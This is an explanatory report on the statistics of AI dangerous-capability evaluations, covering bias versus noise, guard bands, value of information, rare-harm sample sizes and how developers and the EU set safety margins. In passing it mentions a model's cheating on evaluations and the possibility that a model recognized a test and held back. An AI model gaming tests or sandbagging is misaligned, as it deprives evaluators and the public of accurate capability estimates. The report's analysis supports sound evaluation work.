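Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question another assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time is an equal increase in difficulty for an AI model. They estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did, and for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. An interval can therefore account correctly for sampling error and still miss the true horizon if the statistical model used to calculate it is wrong.

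### Errors that average to zero on only one scale

Whether an error averages to zero can depend on the units. Suppose a model's true time horizon is 4 hours, and a test is equally likely to give 2 hours (one doubling too low) or 8 hours (one doubling too high). The errors of −1 and +1 doublings average to zero, but the average result is 5 hours, which is 25% too high.

A test can also be unbiased in hours but biased on a logarithmic scale. If the true value is 4 hours and the test is equally likely to give 2 hours or 6 hours, its errors average to zero in hours. But the average on a logarithmic scale corresponds to √(2 × 6), or about 3.5 hours, which is 13% too low.

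If the error in doublings has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation d, then

average result in hours = true horizon × e^((d ln 2)²/2)

METR's intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a d of roughly 0.9 on the old tasks and 0.54 on the new ones. If the errors averaged zero when measured in doublings, the result in hours would be too high on average, by about 21% with the old tasks and 7% with the new ones. This bias shrinks as the test gets longer, unlike the biases from faulty marking or leaks. But averaging the results of many short tests in hours would not remove it.

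The same issue affects how evaluators combine several people's times on one task. METR uses the geometric mean, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale, and says that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

A decision-maker whose payoffs are linear on some scale should use the posterior mean on that scale. Suppose a developer's posterior for a system's horizon is normal in doublings, centred on 4 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling, and that releasing and restricting the system are equally good at 4.5 hours. If the net harm from release rises linearly with hours, the developer should use the mean in hours, which is 5.1, and restrict the system. If it rises by the same amount with each doubling, they should use the mean in doublings, which is 4 hours, and release it.

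A developer whose losses from error are fixed doesn't have this problem, because the loss-ratio rule depends only on the probability that the horizon exceeds 4.5 hours, which is 43% on either scale.

### When a narrow interval misleads

If a test has both bias and noise, its typical total error is

√(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose weak elicitation lowers every score in the running example by 5 points without the evaluator knowing. The table shows what happens as the test gets longer, for a success rate near 50%.

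| Items | Standard error | Typical total error | Share of 95% intervals that contain true capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 11.2 | 92% |
| 100 | 5 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 48% |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 5.2 | 2% |

The longer tests are more accurate, but their intervals are much more misleading. With 1,600 items, the evaluator would report a margin of about ±2.5 points, but the score is typically off by about 5.

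Near a success rate of 50%, the bias equals the standard error when a test has (50/bias)² items, with the bias in percentage points. This is 100 items for a bias of 5 points and 2,500 for a bias of 1 point. Noise is therefore likely to be the main problem in a test with a few dozen items, while a bias of only 3 points would outweigh noise in a test with 500. This fits METR's estimates for the best models, which depend on 31 long tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tasks could matter far more than noise. GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception, because how its cheating was scored mattered more than noise even with so few long tasks.

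An unnoticed bias can also do more damage when the test is precise. The developer with a loss ratio of 100 accepts at most a 1% chance of danger, and on the 100-item test releases systems that score up to 39.5. If every score is 5 points too low, a system that scores 39.5 has a 7.6% chance of exceeding the threshold. On the 25-item test, the cutoff is 27.0, and the same bias raises the chance at the cutoff to only 2.4%, because the guard band is wider and the score has less weight.

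Over many systems drawn from the same prior, the biased 100-item test would leave this developer slightly worse off than no test, while the biased 25-item test would still be worth about $40,000. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes that the decision-maker knows how the test works and uses its results accordingly.

A developer who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction can treat it as another source of uncertainty. If they think the bias is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total error variance becomes σ² + 25. For the 100-item test, this lowers the weight on the score from 0.8 to 0.67 and widens the guard band from 10.4 to 13.4 points at a loss ratio of 100.

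The arguments about risk aversion, unequal losses and accelerating harm apply to this uncertainty just as they apply to noise, but adding test items can reduce only σ². Even with unlimited items, this developer would learn no more than from an unbiased test of 100 items. To learn more, the developer would have to reduce the bias, for example by auditing the marking or asking another team to try to get better results from the system.

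## Acting near a dangerous-capability threshold

In the running example, the threshold of 50 depends on what an attacker could do with a system. The action line, the score at which the developer acts, also depends on the precision of the test, the prior and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the developer pays for a longer test, the action line should move, but the threshold should stay at 50.

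If a developer publishes only the score at which it acts, others may mistake that score for the level at which danger begins. Suppose a developer using the 100-item test acts on any score above 41.8, a threshold set 8.2 points below the dangerous level to allow for measurement error. A regulator who takes 41.8 for the dangerous level might subtract the 8.2 points again and act on any score above 33.6. The share of systems drawn from the prior that pass would then fall from 56% to 28%, with no new information about the systems.

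Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates the alert threshold in its early-warning tests from the critical capability level itself. Reaching the alert threshold means that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend testing both at the critical level of difficulty and within some margin of it, to track a model's progress. They also advise evaluators to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, so that experts don't debate it after the results are in.

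### Guard bands in metrology

Manufacturers and testing laboratories have long had to decide from approximate measurements whether an item meets a limit. JCGM 106 is a guide to such decisions shared by the International Organization of Legal Metrology and several other bodies. Its ISO/IEC edition (2012) distinguishes *consumer's risk*, the risk of accepting an item that breaks the requirement, from *producer's risk*, the risk of rejecting one that meets it. For a capability evaluation, these are the risks of releasing a dangerous system and of restricting a safe one.

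Under *simple acceptance*, an item passes if its measurement is within the limit. Under *guarded acceptance*, an item passes only if its measurement is on the safe side of the limit by at least the width of the guard band. Under *guarded rejection*, an item fails only if its measurement is over the limit by at least that much. Traffic police practise guarded rejection when they fine only drivers whose measured speed is several kilometres an hour over the limit.

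The choice between the two guarded rules depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for manufactured parts, measurement uncertainty counts against the party offering the proof. A supplier proving that a part is within the limits needs a measurement that is inside them by some margin, and a customer proving that it isn't needs one that is outside them by some margin. By the same principle, a developer would need a score well below 50 to show that a system is safe, and a regulator would need a score well above 50 to show that it is dangerous.

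Suppose each of them wants 95% confidence and the error is normally distributed. The guard band is then 1.645 standard errors, which is 8.2 points on the long test and 16.4 on the short one. The table shows the results for many systems drawn from the prior, about 16% of which are truly above 50.

| Rule | Items | Action line | Dangerous and released (share of all systems) | Safe but restricted (share of all systems) |
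|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 100 | 41.8 | 0.2% | 28% |
| Guarded acceptance | 25 | 33.6 | 0.3% | 52% |
| Simple acceptance | 100 | 50 | 3.5% | 6% |
| Simple acceptance | 25 | 50 | 5.1% | 13% |
| Guarded rejection | 100 | 58.2 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Guarded rejection | 25 | 66.4 | 13% | 0.7% |

Guarded acceptance keeps almost every dangerous system off the market with either test, and a noisier test mainly leads to restrictions on more safe systems. Under guarded rejection, the public bears the risk when results are uncertain, and more than two thirds of the dangerous systems get through even with the long test.

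### A score of 46

A score of 46 is between the two guarded lines on both tests, so the developer can't show that the system is safe and the regulator can't show that it is dangerous. Given the same evidence, guarded acceptance restricts the system and guarded rejection releases it. A system that scored 46 would pass under guarded acceptance only if the test's standard error were below about 2.4 points.

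These lines use only the score and its standard error. If we include the prior, a score of 46 gives a 12% chance that true capability exceeds 50 after the long test and a 16% chance after the short one. *LAB 48 Decision Rules* (2020), a guide for testing laboratories, includes a rule for accepting an item when the probability of a false acceptance is at or below a chosen maximum. If that maximum is 5%, the action line is 43.3 on the long test and 36.7 on the short one. A score of 46 is above both, so the developer still restricts the system. A regulator who needs a 95% chance of danger before acting would still not restrict it.

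Under the loss-ratio rule, a 5% maximum treats a wrong release as 19 times as bad as a wrong restriction. The regulator's 95% standard reverses that ratio. A regulator who adopts that standard because it sounds scientifically rigorous has judged wrong restrictions to be far worse than wrong releases, perhaps without meaning to.

Capability evaluations don't fully meet the conditions for these methods. The ISO/IEC (2012) guide applies to an item with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) also assumes that the measurer has already corrected for all recognized significant systematic effects. But an AI system's success rate depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. On one simulated network attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports gains of up to 59% when evaluators raised the limit from 10 million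 to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Two careful laboratories with different limits could therefore measure different "true" capabilities, and a guard band of 1.645 standard errors would not cover the difference.

### What developers did when they couldn't tell

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These are meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic says its policy required stronger safeguards both for models that reached a threshold and for any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" one. In effect, the policy applied guarded acceptance without specifying the size of the guard band.

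The evidence in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is mostly comparative. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Neither of Anthropic's explanations for activating the protections mentions sampling error. More proxy tasks would have measured the gap between the two models more precisely, but they couldn't have shown how much Claude Opus 4 would help someone build a weapon.

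After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be prepared and to start improving them. Part of what looks like a wide margin therefore came from wanting practice with the safeguards, which didn't depend on how close the model was to the threshold.

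OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it made the same decision for GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026.

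"Definitive evidence" could be missing because of noise, weak elicitation or the gap between tests and real attacks. For GPT-5.3-Codex, noise could have been a large part of the reason. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the model completed none of ten attempts at the 32-step simulated network attack, and lists its success rate as below 5%. Ten attempts are too few to establish a rate that low, because the exact 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 31%.

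In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability. Further evaluations led it to classify the model as Critical in September. Those evaluations could have reduced noise, but they could also have revealed abilities that earlier prompts and tools had missed, so the sequence doesn't show whether the August doubt came from noise or from missed abilities.

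Anthropic faced a different problem in February 2026, when it considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, scoring too high for them to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. More test items of the same difficulty would not have helped. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. A larger survey would have reduced the sampling error, but employees of one company have seen much the same evidence and may all be wrong in the same direction.

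Noise is easier to see in Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of a preset limit of 2. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and the published ratios have no confidence intervals. If the standard error were 0.2, for example, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.6 to 2.4, too wide to show whether Opus 4.5 helped more than Opus 4 or stayed below the limit. The lower result for Opus 4.6 could also be due to bias, if the model recognized the test and held back.

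### The EU's safety margin

The European Union has included a margin in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to defining an acceptable level of risk and using it to decide whether to proceed.

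The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires developers to apply these criteria with a safety margin. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The chapter's examples include capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and attackers getting around the safeguards. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarizes the duty as "quantify the safety margin", but the chapter leaves the margin's size to the developer.

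The examples don't include sampling error, although "uncertainties" in the assessment would cover it. Past accuracy may be the most useful example because it captures both noise and unpredictable bias. Suppose earlier 100-item tests were typically off by 8 points when checked against better evidence, although their standard error was only 5. A guard band at 95% confidence should then be 13.2 points instead of 8.2. Few developers are likely to have such a record yet, because it requires reliable later estimates for many older models.

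A developer who calculates a separate margin for each uncertainty and adds them together could also end up with too large a total. If noise and elicitation error each justify a margin of 8.2 points, and the two errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the combined margin is √(8.2² + 8.2²) = 11.6 points rather than the sum of 16.4. When an error has a known direction, the developer should correct the estimate for it before applying any guard band. For example, if better tools will probably raise a model's capability by 3 points after release, the developer should add the full 3 points to the estimate.

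Uncertainty about a risk mostly counts against the developer under this chapter. For instance, the chapter says appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Commission, by contrast, needs serious and substantiated concern before it can ask for mitigation under Article 93. A score of 46 might therefore oblige a developer that signed the code to strengthen its safeguards without being enough for the Commission to demand that it do so.

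### Current frameworks and common thresholds

Developers' own frameworks mostly handle uncertainty by judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, says the company can't yet specify in detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their systems won't significantly increase the chance of catastrophe. Like guarded acceptance, this counts uncertainty against the developer, but it doesn't set the evaluation result at which the developer must act. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

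Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare several developers' cyber thresholds and find that many are only weakly connected to evidence. Most are qualitative, such as Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low to medium skill. Magic, which builds AI coding systems, is more specific and includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws. Jackson and colleagues recommend quantitative thresholds that still account for uncertainty, so that developers know when they are getting close. To estimate the risk, they propose Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities to link factors such as a model's abilities and attackers' behaviour. Analysts can update these networks as evidence arrives, and a developer could compare the resulting probability with a limit such as 5%.

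*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes minimum thresholds for all companies. For cybersecurity, a model would require enhanced safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate on the simulated network attack was above zero. The paper presents this as protection against acting on a single noisy result, but the confidence bound adds no such protection, because the exact interval it uses excludes zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts would still trigger the safeguards. That is reasonable, since a model that has completed the attack once can evidently do it.

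The rule's weakness is that it can miss capable models. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and one that succeeds 20% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did in its ten attempts, has about a one-in-nine chance. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would catch these models, but with only ten attempts, no model could pass it unless regulators tolerated a success rate of 31%.

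For biological weapons, by contrast, the paper's proposed threshold applies when the 90th percentile of simulated estimates exceeds a preset increase in an attack's chance of success, such as a doubling. A developer would therefore have to act on even a 10% chance that the true increase is that large, which corresponds to a loss ratio of 9. The increase would also have to come from the hardest stages of an attack, such as acquiring materials and delivering the weapon. The paper doesn't treat this as a working rule yet, because nobody has produced the necessary estimates for those stages.

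The third proposal concerns AI research. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores on a composite index of benchmarks rose by 16 points in 134 days. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year.

Noise matters little to that conclusion. If each model's score had a standard error of 2 points and the earlier trend were exact, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.6. But noise of that size would matter for a threshold near 2. Anthropic's own policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, although Anthropic measures this over a longer period and also considers whether automated research is plausibly responsible.

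### Why the developers were cautious

The decisions above don't show that a developer who acts early is risk-averse. A developer could make the same choices because one kind of error is worse than the other, because it suspects that tests understate capability, or because harm accelerates. Anthropic's wish to practise could also lead to these choices.

Suppose a developer using the 100-item test releases a system only if the posterior mean is at least 7.4 points below the threshold. Each explanation in the table can account for that margin. To tell the explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how the margin changes with the length of the test and the size of the stakes.

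| Reason for the 7.4-point margin | Margin with 400 items | Margin with 100 items and twice the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong release costs 19 times as much as a wrong restriction | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Constant risk aversion, with linear payoffs | 2.2 | 14.7 |
| Harm that accelerates with capability | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Belief that scores are 9.2 points too low | 8.7 | 7.4 |

A longer test shrinks the margin unless the developer keeps it because of suspected bias. In that case the margin grows slightly, because the developer gives the misleading score more weight. Doubling the stakes changes the margin only for the risk-averse developer.

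Risk aversion is also the least plausible of these explanations for a large company, because a 7.4-point margin would require a g of about 0.74, and a g of 0.4 already implied extreme caution.

None of the developers' explanations above gives enough information to fill in such a table. A developer could provide it by publishing the threshold and the action line separately, stating how much of the gap between them is an allowance for known bias, and saying in advance where the line would be with a test four times as long. It would also help to know whether the developer next ran more items of the same kind, which would suggest concern about noise, or tried new prompts, new tools or a different team of testers, which would suggest concern about bias.

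### The case against wide margins

Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can deprive people of a model's benefits and lead them to distrust the evaluation when a real risk appears. The running example shows how this could happen. If developers always act early, outsiders learn little from a decision to restrict a system. Under guarded acceptance, only 36% of restricted systems are above the threshold with the long test. With the short test, the share is 23%, not much more than the 16% of all systems that are above the threshold. Under guarded rejection with the long test, the share is 94%.

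Safeguards also burden users and developers. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to block some legitimate requests and add moderate computation, and its security program involved more than 100 separate controls. It reduced the burden by limiting the filters to a narrow class of weapons-related information and exempting some vetted users. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. But its 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving them, so a developer that adopts safeguards provisionally should plan for possibly having to keep them.

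Withholding a model that finds software flaws also deprives defenders of its help, and counting that benefit can substantially lower the estimated harm from release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to the most capable models would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm, without counting any defensive benefit. If defensive use of AI offset 75% of the harm from common, low-skill attacks, the estimate would fall to about $31 billion. Both figures depend on the paper's assumptions, and even the lower one is far above the paper's $1 billion reference level.

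The case against a wide margin is weaker when the developer can add cheap safeguards instead of withholding the system. Suppose, as before, that releasing a dangerous system costs $100 million and withholding a safe one costs $1 million. The developer can also release a system with safeguards that cost $100,000 and prevent 90% of the harm. With p as the chance of danger, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

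release freely: 100p

release with safeguards: 10p + 0.1

withhold: 1 − p

The developer should add safeguards once p exceeds about 0.1% and withhold the system once p exceeds about 8%. On the long test, this means releasing a system without safeguards if it scores up to 35.4, adding safeguards between 35.4 and 44.7, and withholding it above 44.7. If no safeguards were available, the developer would withhold every system that scored above 39.5, so having them justifies acting at lower scores but withholding fewer systems.

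This depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the developer should withhold the system once p exceeds about 1.8%, and most of the benefit disappears. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. It does not claim that any existing scheme achieves this. A system that scores 46 on the long test has a 12% chance of being dangerous, so this developer would withhold it even with safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm.

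## How precise an evaluation needs to be

When a score of 46 leaves a developer unsure about a system, a longer test may resolve the uncertainty. Each added item reduces the noise but takes money and time, and at some point the next item would improve the decision too little to justify them. *Tolerable noise* is the standard error at that point. It can be large if a wrong choice would do little harm, or if almost no result would change the choice.

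### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much a decision-maker expects to gain from seeing a test result before choosing. Without a test, the risk-neutral developer who gains $1 million × (50 − θ) by releasing the system would release it, because the prior mean of θ is 40. A test changes this decision only if it raises the posterior mean μ above 50. The developer then restricts the system and avoids an expected loss of $1 million × (μ − 50). The value of the test is the average of this avoided loss over all possible results, counting it as zero whenever μ is below 50.

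Before the test, μ has a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of r = τ√k. The average excess is therefore

value = r × (f(z) − z × Q(z)), with z = (50 − 40)/r

where f is the density of the standard normal distribution and Q(z) is the probability of exceeding z. For the 100-item test, r is 10 × √0.8 = 8.94 and z is 1.118, so the value is 8.94 × (0.2135 − 1.118 × 0.1318) = 0.59, or about $590,000.

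| Items | Standard error | Value of the test | Value per item added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | $251,000 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 5 | $592,000 | $4,500 |
| 400 | 2.5 | $762,000 | $570 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | $815,000 | $44 |
| Unlimited | 0 | $833,000 | |

If each item costs $1,000, this developer should buy about 150 of them, and the tolerable noise is about 4 points. At $100 an item, the best length is about 525 items and the tolerable noise is about 2 points. Above roughly $10,000 an item, no test is worth its cost. Very short tests are also poor value. For example, success on a one-item test would raise the developer's estimate only to about 42, which wouldn't change the decision.

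Real costs vary at least this much. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, cite 7 to 30 cents per hand for testing language models at poker. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that a single task in some tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars in computation.

A customer who picks the best of several models can make a similar calculation. In *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?*, Liu and Chamberlain (2019) calculate how much better a company's choices become when it measures the options more precisely. By their method, if the true capabilities of five models vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer will on average be 8.2 points better than a random pick after short tests, 10.4 after long ones and 11.6 after perfect ones. Most of the benefit comes from the short tests. Liu and Chamberlain note that a company making few such choices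 may not recover the cost of better measurement.

### Why more caution can make a test less valuable

Without a test, the developer with g = 0.4 restricts the system and gets a certain payoff of zero. A test is valuable to this developer because it may clear the system, which the long test does 75% of the time. With constant risk aversion, the most the developer would pay for a test is the certainty equivalent of choosing with it minus the certainty equivalent of choosing without it. After a perfect test, the payoff would be zero if the system is dangerous and 50 − θ if it is safe. The average of e^(−0.4 × payoff) is then 0.1587 from the dangerous case plus 0.0737 from the safe case, or 0.2324, and the certainty equivalent is −ln(0.2324)/0.4, or $3.65 million.

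That is more than four times what the risk-neutral developer would pay. But an even more cautious developer would pay less. The values below are in millions of dollars.

| Risk aversion × stakes, g | Choice with no test | 25 items | 100 items | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | Release | 1.32 | 2.19 | 2.72 |
| 0.2 | Indifferent | 3.68 | 4.96 | 5.74 |
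| 0.4 | Restrict | 1.16 | 2.62 | 3.65 |
| 0.8 | Restrict | 0.08 | 0.95 | 2.06 |

A test is most valuable at g = 0.2, where a developer without one would be indifferent between releasing and restricting the system. Below 0.2, the developer would release the system without a test, so the test's benefit is preventing the worst losses, which matter more to a more risk-averse developer. Above 0.2, the developer would otherwise restrict the system and get a certain payoff of zero. A test adds a chance of gain, but a more risk-averse developer values it less because it is uncertain. At g = 0.8, the developer would release the system only if it scored 20 or less on the short test, which happens 8% of the time.

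Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, prove a similar result for a perfect test that shows whether a patient needs a treatment that helps the sick and harms the healthy. If the disease is rare, patients would go untreated without the test, so it can save the sick ones from the worst outcome. More risk-averse patients therefore value the test more. If the disease is common, patients would take the treatment without the test, so it only spares healthy people an unnecessary treatment. This improves an outcome that was already good, so more risk-averse patients value the test less.

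*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information in Two-Action Decision Problems* shows the same pattern for perfect information about an investment. The value of that information falls with risk aversion among people who would otherwise reject the investment and rises among those who would otherwise accept it. With partial information, the value still falls in the first group but may not rise in the second.

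The risk-neutral developer in the table would pay least for a perfect test, but this ranking depends on the prior. According to *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, a risk-neutral person pays at least as much as a risk-averse one for perfect information about some projects with no expected profit. If the prior mean were 50 instead of 40, the risk-neutral developer would pay up to $4.0 million for a perfect test, and the developer with g = 0.4 only $1.3 million. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, concludes more generally that attributes of the decision-maker have no consistent effect on the value of information. A regulator therefore can't assume that more cautious developers will buy more precise tests.

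### Rare harms

The standard error is a poor guide to precision when an evaluation looks for behaviour that should almost never happen. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate could easily be one in a thousand.

Kaur instead calculates how strongly a clean result favours the hypothesis that a model is acceptable. Let u be the harm rate of an unsafe model and a the rate of an acceptable one. For n independent trials with no harm, the likelihood ratio is

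((1 − u)/(1 − a))^n

The posterior odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. With 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result lowers the odds by only 23%.

Under the loss-ratio rule, the posterior odds that a release is wrong must be at most 1 to L, where L is how many times worse a wrong release is than a wrong restriction. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at most 1/(L × prior odds). If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be at most 0.01. Kaur's formula then gives these sample sizes.

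| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Trials needed, all without harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

With the running example's prior odds of about 1 to 5, the first figure would be about 580. The acceptable rate matters more than the prior odds. Kaur assumes it is half the unsafe rate. If an acceptable model never caused harm, 459 clean trials would be enough at an unsafe rate of 1%. If the acceptable rate were 0.9%, the developer would need about 4,560 clean trials.

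These figures are the numbers of trials needed for a harm-free result to be convincing, but even an acceptable model is unlikely to produce one. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of completing 915 trials without harm. A more practical test would allow some failures. It would need about 5,000 trials to clear this model about 80% of the time at the same standard of evidence.

The trials must also be independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and Kaur estimates that prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, contain about as much information as half as many independent prompts. The evaluation would then need roughly 1,740 trials instead of 915.

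Comparing two models is harder than testing one against a fixed standard. Kaur calculated how often eight existing test suites would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100, and an 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. Kaur used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the harm rates, so the audit doesn't rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites aren't designed to provoke harmful answers.

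Better methods of provoking harm can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1%, and three independent failures would meet the 0.01 standard. But if the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failures would be much weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. These rates are hypothetical, and measuring them would require reference models known to be unsafe or acceptable.

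Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory, and the paper is a preprint. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check. The harm rates are much harder to establish, especially for attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

### Release, reject or test further

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company that can release a change to its product, reject it, or run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version. An evaluation that predicts the effect on users well enough would let the company skip the A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, estimates this relationship from past changes:

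predicted effect on users = average effect + B × (score change − average score change)

B = C/(V + σ²)

where C is the covariance between a change's true effect on the score and its true effect on users, V is the variance of the true effects on the score, and σ is the standard error of the measured score change. Noise makes B smaller and pulls every prediction toward the average, which is shrinkage again. It also leaves more uncertainty around each prediction.

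The company releases a change if the chance that it doesn't help users is at most α, and rejects it if the chance that it does help is at most α. It A/B tests everything else. An α of 10% for releases corresponds to a loss ratio of 9. Schultzberg illustrates the rule with a customer-support system.

| Standard error of the score change, in points | Smallest improvement for release, in points | Share of changes released without an A/B test |
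|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.18 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.94 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 18% |
| 0 | 2.16 | 20% |

In this example, reducing the standard error from 0.5 to zero would achieve little. Even then, the company could release only a fifth of its changes directly, because the score explains only 60% of the variation in their effects on users.

The limit on wrong releases holds exactly only if the effects are normally distributed, the company knows the relationship, and new changes resemble old ones. In simulations with a 5% limit and 100 past changes, an average of 3.3% of releases were wrong, but the rate exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulated histories. The company also stops learning how users respond to changes it releases without an A/B test, so Schultzberg recommends A/B testing a random sample of them.

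Schultzberg also applied the rule to 183 headline changes that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent all 183 changes to A/B tests. More precise scores would not have helped, because noise accounted for only about 7% of the variance in score changes. The result doesn't show that evaluations generally predict poorly, since informative headlines don't necessarily get more clicks.

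A developer can't run an A/B test to find out whether attackers will succeed with a dangerous system. The closest equivalent is further evaluation before release, perhaps including a trial with a small group of vetted users.

### Buying precision where the choice could change

The developer in the running example can also test in stages. It first assigns a numerical loss to each kind of mistake, which determines the action line for a test of any length. It can then run 25 items and calculate how likely another 75 would be to change its choice. The value of the extra items depends heavily on the first score.

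| Score on the first 25 items | Value of 75 more: risk-neutral, linear payoffs | Value of 75 more: risk-neutral, loss ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Under $200 | $159,000 |
| 35 | $21,000 | $540,000 |
| 55 | $1.16 million | $47,000 |
| 60 | $2.2 million | $17,000 |

At $1,000 an item, the developer with linear payoffs should continue past the first 25 items only if the score on them is between about 40 and 80. This developer would stop after 25 items about half the time and use 62 items on average, giving up only about $8,000 of the $592,000 that the full 100-item test is worth. The developer with a loss ratio of 100 should continue after a first score of 35, because more items might clear the system, but should stop and restrict the system after a first score of 60.

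*Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses similar reasoning for a company that has to assign models to many kinds of work within a budget. Khosravi and Huo find the best assignment under the current estimates. They then lower the estimates for the chosen models as far as the evidence allows, raise those for the alternatives, and solve the problem again. If the original assignment is still the best, the company can stop testing, however uncertain the individual scores are. If a different assignment is now the best, the company should test the models on which the two assignments differ.

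A developer who needs more precision can add new items or repeat the old ones. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly across items, asking 100 items twice gives a standard error of 4.1 points, the same as asking 150 items once. Repeating is cheaper if writing a new item costs more than running one, but repeating the same 100 items can't get the standard error below 2.9 points. Li and colleagues reduced noise by correcting poker results for luck in the cards and in the agent's own random choices. Without the correction, a typical comparison needed 74 times as many hands to reach the same precision. That ratio fell to 1.37 with a stricter method that guarantees its error rate for any number of hands.

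#### Looking at results early

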